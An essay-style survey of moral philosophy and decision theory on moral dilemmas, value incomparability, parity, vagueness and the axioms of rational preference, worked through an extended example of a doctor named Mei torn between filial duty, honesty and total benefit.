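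Williams and van Fraassen keep "ought implies can" and reject agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. Williams says that people in a dilemma think they ought to do each of two things, each of which they can do, but don't think they ought to do both. Many similar words don't agglomerate. Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Williams grants that this doesn't prove his point, since "ought" may behave differently. McConnell points out that necessity does agglomerate, and many logicians treat obligation as a kind of moral necessity.

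In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) objects that Williams gives up too much. Suppose the law obliges Smith to fight in the army or do alternative service, but Smith is a pacifist and ought not to fight. Smith should obviously do alternative service, but standard deontic logic reaches this conclusion only by first combining the two duties. Beirlaen proposes that two duties combine only when the agent can fulfil both. This rule allows Smith's duties to be combined but not the student's, since the student cannot fulfil both.

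This restriction is not enough if the student has both a duty to stay and a duty not to stay. In standard deontic logic, someone who ought to stay also ought to "stay or rob a bank", since staying is one way of doing that. The student could fulfil both this duty and the duty not to stay, but only by robbing a bank. The two duties would therefore combine into a duty to rob a bank. Beirlaen follows Williams in describing every conflict as two duties that only circumstances make incompatible, and suggests that this may avoid known problems with restricted agglomeration. This blocks the duty to rob a bank only if we also reject the broad form of transfer, which would bring back the duty not to stay.

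Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman use arguments like these to show that dilemmas are impossible. They think the principles are true because of what "ought" means, so lines 1 to 3 can't all be true. In Zimmerman's view, Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other, and she fulfils it whichever she saves. We already think this way about a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people. This view is less comfortable in Sophie's case, where she has to condemn one child to save the other.

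So there are several ways to avoid the contradiction, and none requires Mei to give up a value. She may not need them, because both arguments concern what an agent ought to do all things considered. If one of her duties overrides the others, as Ross would expect, only that one is her duty all things considered.

### What remains after the choice

Williams's case for dilemmas rests largely on how people feel after a conflict. When people discover that two of their beliefs can't both be true, at least one tends to weaken, and they stop holding whichever one they decide is false. But a desire can remain after someone acts on a conflicting desire, if only as regret for what they missed. Williams thinks duties resemble desires in this respect. Someone who breaks a promise may be convinced that it was for the best, and still regret it and try to make it up to the other person. Philosophers use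 the term "moral residue" for the regret, guilt or duty to make amends that can remain after such a conflict.

Williams argues that this is more than natural distress at hurting somebody, because breaking a promise would not trouble people in this way unless they thought they ought to keep their promises. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon kills his daughter so that the Greek expedition against Troy can go ahead. Williams thinks Agamemnon would lie awake "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty".

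McConnell replies that the argument depends on which feeling is appropriate. Regret is appropriate whenever something bad has happened, even if nobody did wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a leg with too little anaesthetic will regret the pain but has no reason to feel guilty. Remorse involves believing that one has done wrong. If defenders of dilemmas say the student should feel remorse whatever he does, they assume he does wrong either way, which is what they set out to prove.

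Guilt and amends are weak evidence of wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral dilemmas describes Bill, a careful driver who kills a boy when the boy's sledge skids under the car. Bill is not at fault, but we would find it strange if he felt no guilt. Similarly, a coach who rightly picks one player over another may still owe the second player some encouragement. Fives (2024) also argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why people should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed.

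McConnell's reply shows that moral residue doesn't prove that dilemmas exist, but it doesn't affect Williams's comparison with beliefs. Suppose Mei rightly decides to nurse her father and breaks a promise to her colleagues to do so. The promise still matters, so she can still owe them an apology and some extra shifts later. A value can be outweighed without being mistaken, so Mei can keep acting on values from several traditions and need not discard one each time they clash.

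McConnell also argues against dilemmas from the fact that people ask for advice. Sartre's student asked for it, which makes sense if there was one right answer that he didn't know. If he was in a dilemma and knew it, he already knew that he ought to do each thing, so he didn't need advice. Defenders can answer that he needed it to find out whether his case was a real dilemma. McConnell objects that if people can never tell whether a case is a real dilemma, they have no grounds for believing that there are any. That doesn't seem to follow, because people can have good evidence that neither option is better without being certain. Sophie has such evidence, since her reasons for saving each child are the same.

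### Consistent codes that don't say what to do

A defence lawyer has to keep a client's secrets and also be candid with the court, which includes reporting a client's perjury. In a world where clients never lied under oath, lawyers could do both, so the rules are consistent by Marcus's test. McConnell points out that this doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied. He thinks Kant, Mill and Ross worried less about inconsistency in dilemmas than about a lack of guidance. A moral theory can fail to guide people by requiring incompatible acts or by giving no answer. A theory that permits either of two acts does give an answer, though perhaps not the help people wanted.

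Matchett (2011) makes a similar point about Beirlaen's logic in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*. Even a perfect logic of obligation would only show that Agamemnon's two duties are consistent. He could not use it to decide which to fulfil, and it would not explain why he chose as he did. Marcus thought that when both choices are morally acceptable, people may decide by asking what kind of person they want to be, which makes the choice partly a question of integrity. She also thought we have a duty to arrange our lives and institutions so that dilemmas are rare. Mei's clinic could help by granting leave to people with sick parents.

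The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a related problem under the heading "Multiple Moralities". The heading refers to the obligations that come with particular roles, as distinct from those everyone has, rather than to different moral traditions. A lawyer who learns from a client where a body is may have a general duty to tell the family and a professional duty to keep silent. According to the entry, it is implausible that either kind of duty always takes priority. One person may also have several roles. In Margaret Edson's play *Wit*, Dr Kelekian is a patient's oncologist, a researcher and a teacher, and he does not seem able to fulfil the obligations of all three.

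Politicians face what philosophers call the problem of dirty hands. Michael Walzer argues that they must sometimes do wrong for the good of the state, for example by making a deal with a dishonest party boss to win an election. The entry calls it strange that Walzer considers this a genuine dilemma but also says which option to choose. It concludes that those who deny dilemmas need a principled way to settle conflicts between roles, and that theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism could show how the moralities of different roles are related.

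Mei's roles as a daughter and an employee also conflict. More guidance would have to come from a clearer idea of what each duty involves.

### Making duties more specific

Henry Richardson proposed in 1990 that people can often resolve a conflict between norms by specifying them. Specifying a norm means adding details about who should do what, when, how or for whom. Whatever satisfies the narrower norm must still count as satisfying the original one, and the added details must be relevant to the original. Richardson contrasts this with applying a rule mechanically and with weighing duties by intuition. A specification is justified if it makes the agent's norms fit together better and support one another.

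Mei might specify "look after your parents" as "make sure your parents have good care, and give them your own time every day". The clinic is close to her father's home, so she could hire a nurse, visit each evening and keep her contract. This is a plausible account of what filial duty has always required. It respects the Confucian demand for personal attention, and she could recommend it to any colleague with a sick parent.

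She could also specify "do not lie" as "do not lie, except on a medical certificate when your father is ill". This removes the conflict too, but it is ad hoc, because her only reason for the exception is that she wants it. It also doesn't fit her reasons for caring about honesty, since her colleagues have to rely on medical documents. She can test an exception by asking whether she would accept it from someone whose father she had never met. Such tests rule out the crudest excuses, but two honest people may still specify the same duty differently.

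Specification can even repair rules that fail Marcus's test. In 517 Emperor Wu of Liang, a devout Buddhist, replaced the animals sacrificed in the imperial ancestral temple with offerings made of flour. If the duty is to honour the ancestors with an offering, he specified it in a way that did not conflict with the precept against killing. But many at court protested that he had abandoned the duty, because the ancestors would no longer receive the blood offerings due to them.

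Williams objected to R. M. Hare's similar view that people whose duties conflict should modify their principles. If this were all they needed to do, they could regret only that their principles had been too simple, and would face the same situation again without qualms. Marcus doubted that adding qualifications would always produce a better reason for one act than for the other. It could not do so for Sophie, because any relevant detail she added to "protect your child" would apply to both children.

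## Comparing values that have no common measure

After Mei has made her duties as specific as she honestly can, she may still have to ask whether nursing her father (H) or taking the relief post (R) is better overall. Filial duty favours H and total benefit favours R, and it is unclear how anyone could compare such different values.

### Ranking without a unit

Two values are incommensurable if they have no common unit of measurement. The idea comes from Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans found that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. But the diagonal is visibly longer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) points out, the Greeks could therefore rank the two lengths without being able to state the difference in whole units.

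Two options are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds between them. Incomparable options must involve incommensurable values, because a common unit would let us compare them. But options can involve incommensurable values and still be comparable. Suppose Mei's father had only sprained his wrist and a neighbour was cooking for him, while the relief post was the only clinic in a town with cholera. R would plainly be better, and Mei could see that without an exchange rate between filial duty and total benefit.

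To choose between two options, an agent would only have to know that no sensible exchange rate between her values could change the result. Suppose staying scores 4 for filial duty and 0 for total benefit, and going scores 3 and 10. If filial duty has weight *w* and total benefit has weight 1 − *w*, going is ahead by 10 − 11*w*. It loses only if *w* is above 10/11, which would make filial duty count more than ten times as much as total benefit. Someone who can't say whether *w* is a third or two thirds can still be sure that it is below 10/11.

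An agent can also compare values that have no common unit by giving one strict priority over the other. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes the most extreme deontologists as holding that duties "trump" utility, so that no amount of good can justify a lie. They can rank honesty against welfare in every conflict without measuring both in a common unit. More moderate deontologists let utility override duty above some threshold, for example when a lie would prevent a nuclear war.

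People sometimes call a refusal to trade incomparability when it is really a ranking. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that part of being a friend is regarding friendship and money as incomparable. Chang replies that incomparability works the same way in both directions, but someone who would never sell a friend might gladly give up money for one. Such a person seems to rank friendship higher.

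### The small-improvement argument

Raz also supplied the standard example of two options that are hard to rank. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The argument that the careers are not equally good goes like this:

1. The law career is neither better nor worse than the clarinet career.
2. The law career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original law career.
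3. The improved law career is still not better than the clarinet career.
4. So the two original careers were not equally good.

Line 4 follows because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. If two suitcases weigh the same, whatever is heavier than the first is heavier than the second. Lines 1 and 4 together imply that neither career is better than the other and that they aren't equally good.

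This resembles the test that separated a preferential gap from indifference in the apple and orange case. The decision theorist R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Raz's version is about the value of the careers rather than anyone's attitudes. A student might have a preferential gap between law and music only because they haven't thought about it enough, and that wouldn't show that neither career is better.

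We can conclude that the careers are incomparable only if we also assume that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis. Raz accepts it and concludes that the careers are incomparable. Others reject it, or doubt that lines 1 and 3 are true.

### Is there a ranking nobody can see?

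Donald Regan thinks that one of the three relations always holds, and that in hard cases people can't tell which. This suspicion is natural, because people are least reliable when they compare very different things, and the argument depends on those comparisons.

Chang answers with an example about taste. Suppose a sharp, full-bodied coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than a cup of jasmine tea. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first one, but not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it's hard to see what fact you could be missing. When the philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of one drink fades before you taste the next, she changed the example to two dresses side by side.

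This is convincing about drinks and dresses, but Mei has no such authority over whether H is better than R. Chang therefore offers another version that doesn't rely on judgements about a particular pair. It starts with a law career that is clearly worse than the clarinet career because the pay is so low, and raises the salary one dollar at a time until the law career is clearly better. If a single dollar can never take it from worse to better, then at some salary in between it is neither. It can't be exactly equal there either, because fifty cents more would then make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart.

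Regan could reply that the law career becomes better at an exact dollar amount, though nobody could find it. This reply is consistent but hard to believe, and nothing in the careers seems to explain why it should be that amount.

### Raz's incomparability

Raz takes the judgements about the two careers at face value, so he holds that it is false that law is better, false that music is better, and false that they are equally good. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, calls this the standard account. Its main advantage is that it needs only the small-improvement argument and the ordinary assumption that there are only three ways to compare.

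Its critics argue that comparison never fails in this way. In *The Case for Comparability* (2020), Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defend a principle about all comparative expressions, from "taller" to "better". If such a word applies to two things, one of them is at least as tall, or as good, as the other. Some of their arguments start from the claim that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. This claim sounds undeniable, and it implies that two careers can be incomparable only if both are good or neither is. Suppose the clarinet career falls just short of being good. A raise that just makes the law career good would also make it better than the clarinet career, however small the raise. Since people can set the standard for a good career higher or lower, the argument leaves very little room for incomparability.

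*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to these arguments. A defender of Raz can also question the starting claim. If being a good career depends on several things at once, a small raise might be just enough to make the law career good without making up for the advantages that only the clarinet career has. Neither side has a decisive case, but Raz has to give up a principle that most people would readily accept.

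### Parity and the argument from small steps

Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She thinks they may be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She argues from the example of Mozart and Michelangelo, assuming that neither is more creative and that they aren't equally creative.

Chang compares Mozart with a very bad imaginary sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi, so the difference between music and sculpture doesn't rule out comparison. We can then imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last in one respect, running from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang thinks such a small change can't turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones. If she is right, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including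 Michelangelo. But Mozart is not more creative than Michelangelo, less creative, or equally creative, so there must be a fourth way for them to compare.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the same reasoning would prove that nobody is rich. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. This argument, called a sorites, fails because "rich" has no sharp boundary. Chang was aware of this problem and argued that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative". Elson grants this for the sake of argument but suggests that the vagueness may lie in which artists are comparable with Mozart. Talentlessi may clearly be comparable and Michelangelo clearly not, with a blurred border between them. Each step from one to the other would then look harmless, as each extra pound does. If the border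 is sharp instead, one small step does make the difference, and Chang can't assume that it doesn't without begging the question. *Parity and Comparability* raises a similar concern about this premise.

The objection removes the main argument for parity, but it doesn't show that parity doesn't exist. It is also hard to say what parity would be like. If we give each career a range of values, say 60 to 80 for law and 65 to 75 for the clarinet, and call one better only if its whole range is higher, then the improved law career, at 61 to 81, is not better than the original. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that representing values by intervals is incompatible with parity.

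She also limits the argument from small steps to cases where people can balance one consideration against another, which matters for Mei. Economists of the 1930s thought nobody could compare one person's well-being with another's, but they could still call one situation better if at least one person was better off in it and nobody was worse off. By that rule, a situation that gives two people 10 and 9 is incomparable with one that gives them 9 and 10. Raising the 9 in the second to 10 makes it better than the first, so here a tiny change does make incomparable situations comparable.

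When applied to one person's values, the same rule is the unanimity rule, which says you should prefer X to Y only when X is better by at least one of your values and worse by none. If Mei refuses to weigh her values against each other and uses only this rule, the argument for parity doesn't apply to her options.

### Vagueness

In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), Broome compares an adventurous career with a secure one at every possible income. The secure career is better if its income is very high and worse if its income is very low. Between these may lie a zone with no definite answer. On Raz's account, it is false throughout this zone that either career is better. The zone should have blurred edges, because it seems absurd that one particular penny makes the secure career better.

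Broome argues that Raz's zone can't have blurred edges. If the top edge were blurred, then near it, it would be false that the adventurous career is better, and neither true nor false that the secure career is better. Broome thinks this would give the secure career an advantage, and that any advantage makes it better, so the edge would not be blurred. He calls this the collapsing principle: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. The zone would therefore need sharp edges, which Broome finds incredible, so he concludes that it is neither true nor false, anywhere in the zone, that either career is better.

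Broome defends the principle with a story about Canberra, where each new suburb is named after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one. Suppose only two candidates are left, Exe and Wye. It is false that Wye is greater than Exe, but it isn't false that Exe is greater than Wye. The suburb should then obviously be named after Exe, but this doesn't show that Exe is greater. Choosing Exe could be right simply because Exe can't be the lesser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several counterexamples to the principle, and *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) shows how a formal model can contain both vagueness and genuine incommensurability. Broome admits that his view still has a sharp line between the incomes at which "the secure career is better" is true and those at which it is not quite true.

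The vagueness view doesn't depend on that principle, and Elson defends the view without it in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*. The best reason to accept the view is its simplicity. Almost everyone already accepts that words such as "bald" and "impressive" are vague. If "better" is vague too, and its vagueness explains the hard cases, we don't need to posit a new relation or a special failure of comparison.

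Mei's table shows how the explanation works. If we leave honesty aside, H scores 10 for filial duty and 4 for total benefit, and R scores 0 and 10. With a share *w* of the weight on filial duty, H gets 4 + 6*w* and R gets 10 − 10*w*, so H wins if *w* is above 0.375. Suppose Mei's values determine only that *w* is between 0.25 and 0.5. Then H is better on some acceptable weightings and R on others. A small improvement wouldn't change this. If R's score for total benefit rose to 10.5, the turning point would move only to about 0.39, still inside her range.

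According to the most popular theory of vagueness, a vague statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. "H is better" and "R is better" both fail this test, but "one of them is better or they are equally good" passes because it is true whichever weight she picks. In this respect, the vagueness view is closer to Regan's than to Raz's.

### What this means for the choice between H and R

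The four explanations give Mei different advice:

| Explanation | How H and R compare | What Mei can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but she can't tell which | Think more, ask for advice, then take the option more likely to be better |
| Incomparability | They don't | Take either, since her reasons don't rank them |
| Parity | Neither is better and they aren't equal, but they are comparable | Take either, or commit herself to one |
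| Vagueness | Her values leave it unsettled | Choose a weight within the range her values allow |

Chang thinks that committing to an option can create new reasons for it. Whichever explanation is right, Mei should be careful if she later changes her mind, because a series of swaps that each seem acceptable can leave her with a worse version of what she started with.

Mei's reactions to small improvements can't show her which explanation is right, because someone who is unsure which of two options is better may also be unmoved by a small improvement to one of them. For a similar reason, *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. The argument does give good reason to think that H and R are not exactly equal in value. Which explanation is right seems to depend on how Mei treats her values. If she is willing to weigh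 them but has no exact weights, vagueness explains her difficulty without any new relation. If she thinks it would be wrong to weigh her father against strangers at all, incomparability is the better description.

### Covering values

In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays, Chang argues that every comparison needs a "covering value", the respect in which one thing is better than another. Philosophy may be better than pushpin, a children's game, as a way to gain understanding and worse as a way to relax, so someone who says only that philosophy is better hasn't said enough for us to agree or disagree. Without a suitable covering value, a comparison can neither succeed nor fail. For example, the number four is neither tastier than a dream, nor less tasty, nor incomparable with it in taste, because neither has a taste.

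Chang mentions two moral codes that people might call incomparable, the samurai code of honour and the Protestant work ethic. We could compare how efficiently they reduce a trade deficit, but a person torn between them wants a comparison closer to "goodness as a moral code". A samurai and a Calvinist could both use that phrase, but they would probably mean different things by it. The samurai would ask whether a code makes people loyal to their lord, and the Calvinist whether it makes them diligent in their work. If they share only the phrase, MacIntyre's complaint that rival traditions have no common standard applies. Chang sets that problem aside because she is interested in comparisons within one way of life.

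Mei has to rank H against R, not Confucianism against utilitarianism. Her covering value can be what she has most reason to do, given everything she cares about. Chang allows a covering value to be just a list of the relevant considerations. People from different traditions can easily share a list, and Mei can put filial duty, honesty and total benefit on hers. But a bare list has no weights, so it supports only the unanimity rule. Under that rule, H, K and R are all incomparable with one another, because each beats each of the others on at least one value.

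In her later encyclopedia entry, Chang argues that a list is not enough. She imagines an emergency doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day but works sixteen and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. The doctor hasn't made a mistake about the value of human life. The choice concerns a whole life with several goods in it, and this determines how much a meal counts against an extra hour of work. A Confucian or a utilitarian would get an overall standard like this from their tradition. Mei has to form her own, and until she does, her list doesn't settle how much each item counts against the others.

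Philosophers also disagree about whether the agent needs to compare her options at all. Chang thinks that justified choice depends on comparison, and gives the example of a piano competition. If the judge awards the prize to Anastice, Beatrice is entitled to hear that Anastice showed more musical talent. Saying that Anastice played delightfully would not justify the award, because Beatrice may have played more delightfully. Elizabeth Anderson, another contributor to the collection, thinks that norms of rationality can justify a choice between incomparable options.

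A competition is a special case, because the judge's job is to compare. If the relief organisation asked Mei why she stayed at home, she could say that her father was ill and needed her. She wouldn't have to claim that he mattered more than the people abroad. It seems enough that she had a good reason and that no other option was better. She could have defended going abroad in the same way.

### Looking at the options in more detail

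People can sometimes avoid weighing their values against each other by describing their options in more detail. London and Mohseni (2025) develop this idea mathematically in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. They resolve conflicts by adding detail to acts, whereas Richardson added it to duties. An option such as "tell my friend the truth" covers many possible acts, which the agent may value very differently once she distinguishes them.

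In the simplest case, the agent divides an option A into two versions. She doesn't yet know how much she will value them, but the theory assumes that her present valuation of A already reflects what she expects to find:

U(A) = E[*q* · *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) · *u*₂]

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values she will give the two versions, *q* is the probability that A would take the first form, and E is the average over everything she might discover. London and Mohseni call this the refinement reflection principle. It means she can't expect A as a whole to look better or worse after she has thought about it. She can still expect to gain from thinking, because afterwards she can choose the better version. If the versions are equally likely and turn out to be worth 7 and 1, A was worth 4, but she can now choose the version worth 7.

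Their dilemma theorem extends this to an agent with two values who refuses to weigh them or doesn't know how. Option A is better than its alternative on the first value and worse on the second. The theorem applies if she leaves open a range of results in which one version of A is at least as good as everything else on both values, and strictly better on at least one. Closer examination then has a positive probability of revealing such a version, because any such range she leaves open has a probability above zero. If she finds one, she can choose it without deciding how to weigh the values, because it is best under any weighting.

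Suppose a friend asks what you think of their novel, which isn't very good. You care about honesty and kindness, and can either tell the truth or change the subject:

| Option | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the subject | 5 | 6 |
| Tell the truth | 8 | 4 |
| Tell the truth in person, starting with the good chapters | 9 | 7 |
| Tell the truth in a two-line message | 7 | 1 |

At first you see only the top two rows. Telling the truth is better if honesty has more than 40 per cent of the weight, and otherwise changing the subject is better. Then you think about how you would tell the truth, and find the two versions in the bottom rows. If they are equally likely, they average 8 for honesty and 4 for kindness, so your original scores were right. But the conversation in person scores higher than changing the subject on both values, so you no longer need to know how much weight honesty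 has.

With less luck, the two versions might have scored 5 and 3 for kindness. They would still have averaged 4, but even the gentler version would have been less kind than changing the subject, so having more options would not have resolved the dilemma.

The theorem guarantees only that the probability of success is above zero, so it could be one in a million. London and Mohseni call their condition mild because it fails only if the agent is certain that no version of the act could win on both values. But people are sometimes certain of this. Sophie, for example, knows that no way of giving up one child will save both. Dividing an option is also useless if the agent can't control which version she gets. If the outcome depends on your friend's mood and you can't tell what it is, distinguishing a good mood from a bad one won't help you choose.

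Thinking takes time as well. London and Mohseni show that if each round of reflection brings a fixed loss and the expected gains shrink, the agent should stop when the next expected gain is smaller than the loss. With expected gains of 5, 2 and 1 and a loss of 1.5 per round, she should stop after two rounds. But this rule requires a single scale for gains and losses, which someone with incommensurable values doesn't have. Mei's father is already ill, so she can't reflect indefinitely, but she would have to judge more roughly when to stop.

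Mei could resign openly and nurse her father without the false certificate, but she would lose the sick pay that helps with his care. Suppose this option scores 7 for filial duty, 4 for honesty and 4 for total benefit. It is more honest than H but worse for her father, and R still scores far higher on total benefit. To beat R on every value, some way of staying at home would have to do as much good as working at the relief post. The patients there need someone on the spot, so Mei can be fairly sure that no such option exists.

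## What the axioms of rational preference require

No option is best by all three of Mei's values, so whatever she chooses, another option will be better by at least one of them. Her preferences can still be consistent. Decision theorists have a standard test of consistency, expected utility theory, which applies to anyone's preferences, moral or not.

### The four axioms

The theory covers preferences between prospects, which can be sure outcomes or lotteries. X ≻ Y means that the agent strictly prefers X to Y, and X*p*Y stands for a lottery that results in X with probability *p* and otherwise in Y. The theory follows from the four axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments*:

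| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers one of any two prospects or is indifferent between them | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X |
| Transitivity | If X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both sides does not change a strict preference | If X ≻ Y, then X*p*Z ≻ Y*p*Z whenever 0 < *p* < 1 |
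| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then X*p*Z ≻ Y ≻ X*q*Z for some *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of deciding whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. Someone who can't compare these outcomes and isn't indifferent between them violates the completeness axiom.

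Gustafsson illustrates transitivity with sugar in coffee. Suppose you care only about taste and can't tell one lump from two, or two from three, so you are indifferent within each pair. But you can tell one lump from three, and you prefer three. Your preferences then violate transitivity, although they don't form a cycle of strict preferences.

In his example for independence, many people would take $1 million for sure over a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. The same people might take a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since they could now end up with nothing either way. But each option in the second choice is equivalent to a two-in-three chance of getting the corresponding option in the first, and otherwise nothing, so independence forbids switching to the riskier option.

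You would violate continuity if you preferred two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refused any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. Most people don't behave this way, even though it sounds sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most of us would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny chance of being killed by a car.

### Mei's values in a single ranking

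Nothing in these axioms concerns where an agent's values come from or how many there are. They constrain only the pattern of the resulting preferences. Mei can therefore satisfy them with three values, for example by giving each a weight and adding up the weighted scores. Here are her totals for two sets of weights:

| Weights for filial duty, honesty and benefit | H | K | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
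| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 | H, then K, then R |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 6.2 | R, then K, then H |

With the first set of weights, for instance, H gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2. Both rankings are complete because, for any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. They are transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive. Any other weights would also give a complete and transitive ranking, even with thirty values instead of three. Whether Mei has good grounds for a particular set of weights is a separate question.

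If she values each lottery at its average total, she also satisfies continuity and independence. Under the first set of weights, K lies exactly halfway between R and H. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of H and a 40 per cent chance of R is worth 5.24, which is better than K, and reversing the chances lowers its value to 4.76, which is worse than K, so continuity holds here. Independence holds because mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries adds the same amount to each and shrinks the difference between them without changing which is better.

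John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that the connection runs in both directions. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, called a utility function, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU = *p*₁*u*(O₁) + *p*₂*u*(O₂) + …

Here O₁, O₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are their probabilities. The function isn't unique. If we multiply all of Mei's totals by ten, or add seven to each, they still describe the same preferences.

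A utility function only describes a ranking, though the word "utility" misleads people into thinking that Mei must have a fourth value, which the other three serve. If Mei nurses her father, she does so because he is ill and needs her, and the 6.2 records where that option stands among the others. We also can't tell from the ranking how many values produced it, because a person who cared only about filial duty would rank H first, K second and R third too.

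Utility functions can also represent values that have nothing to do with good results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the description of an outcome can include that the agent lied to bring it about, and can distinguish the agent's own lies from other people's. Mei's honesty score does this by giving H a zero for the false certificate, even if nobody ever finds out.

### Absolute priority for promises

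Some mixed moralities do break an axiom. Suppose Mei believes, as Kant did on Ross's reading, that no amount of good can justify breaking a promise. She considers total benefit only when her options are equal with regard to promises. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

As long as Mei knows what each option involves, her choices look like those of someone who weighs her values against each other. If she gives honesty and promises absolute priority, she ranks K first, R second and H third. Weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 would give the same order, with totals of 9.3 for K, 4.1 for R and 0.7 for H. Absolute priority and weighting differ when she has to take risks.

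Suppose Mei has promised to open the clinic at eight tomorrow morning. This evening she could vaccinate children in a village across the river, but if the last ferry back fails, she will be late. The best outcome is that she vaccinates the children and opens on time, the next best is that she stays at home and opens on time, and the worst is that she vaccinates the children and is stranded. Continuity implies that the trip is worthwhile if the ferry is reliable enough. But if promises have absolute priority and staying at home carries no risk of breaking hers, no ferry that might fail is reliable enough, even one that fails once in ten million crossings.

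Mei's preferences are still orderly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes Hausner's result that if we drop continuity and keep the other axioms, an agent's utilities become lists of numbers compared lexically, so that later numbers matter only when earlier ones tie. For Mei, the first number could be the probability that she keeps her promise and the second the expected benefit. Staying at home, at (1, 0), then beats a trip worth (0.999, 1,000), and a trip worth (1, 5) would beat both.

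It may be irrational to break continuity in this way, because almost everything Mei does carries some chance of breaking a promise. If keeping promises takes absolute priority, she should spend the evening buying a second alarm clock, and perhaps a third, in case she oversleeps. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) considers whether an absolutist could be less strict about risk. The priority could apply only when a breach is certain, but then it would hardly ever apply.

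Another option is to ignore risks below some threshold. Suppose Mei's threshold is 1 per cent, and she could make two trips that each carry an independent 0.8 per cent chance of making her break a promise. She may make either trip, whether or not she makes the other, but she may not make both, because the chance of at least one breach would be about 1.6 per cent. Huemer finds the same pattern in criminal justice. A court may be sure enough of each defendant's guilt to convict, but a system that convicts thousands of people on such evidence will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

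An absolute rule against lying is easier to follow than one against breaking promises. Mei can't be sure she will get to the clinic on time, but she can usually tell whether she is trying to deceive someone. Huemer discusses a similar defence of absolute rules against harming people intentionally. He replies that people may have unconscious intentions, though one could restrict the rule to conscious ones. A harder problem is that someone may intend to harm a person who is only probably guilty. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, defends moral constraints against this kind of criticism by distinguishing several types of theory that the debate had treated as one, so the objection from risk may not defeat every theory with such constraints.

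Mei could avoid the problem by giving promises a very large but finite weight. If a breach counted a million times as much as vaccinating the village, she would go whenever the chance of being stranded was below one in a million. That would satisfy continuity and make little difference on most days, but it would also mean that enough good could justify breaking a promise, which the absolutist denies. I think most people who call promises sacred would accept the finite weight if they had to use it to make everyday plans, but a strict Kantian would not.

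### Refusing to trade values off

Mei may instead refuse to weigh her values and use only the unanimity rule. This violates completeness, because the rule doesn't rank H, K and R against one another. It doesn't violate transitivity, because if X is at least as good as Y by every value, and Y is at least as good as Z by every value, then X is at least as good as Z by every value.

Whether the gaps are a fault depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists equate preferences with choices. On that view, Mei's preferences are complete whatever she thinks, since she has to do something. Most philosophers think a preference is a judgement that explains a choice, and Mei can choose H without judging it better than R. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of them also hold that rationality governs the judgements people make but doesn't require them to judge every pair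 of options.

Gustafsson defends completeness mainly by arguing that agents with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Gustafsson also suggests that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. People can then have complete preferences without having thought about every pair, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody has time to compare everything, but it doesn't show that Mei's preferences are complete, because she has compared H and R at length and still doesn't rank them.

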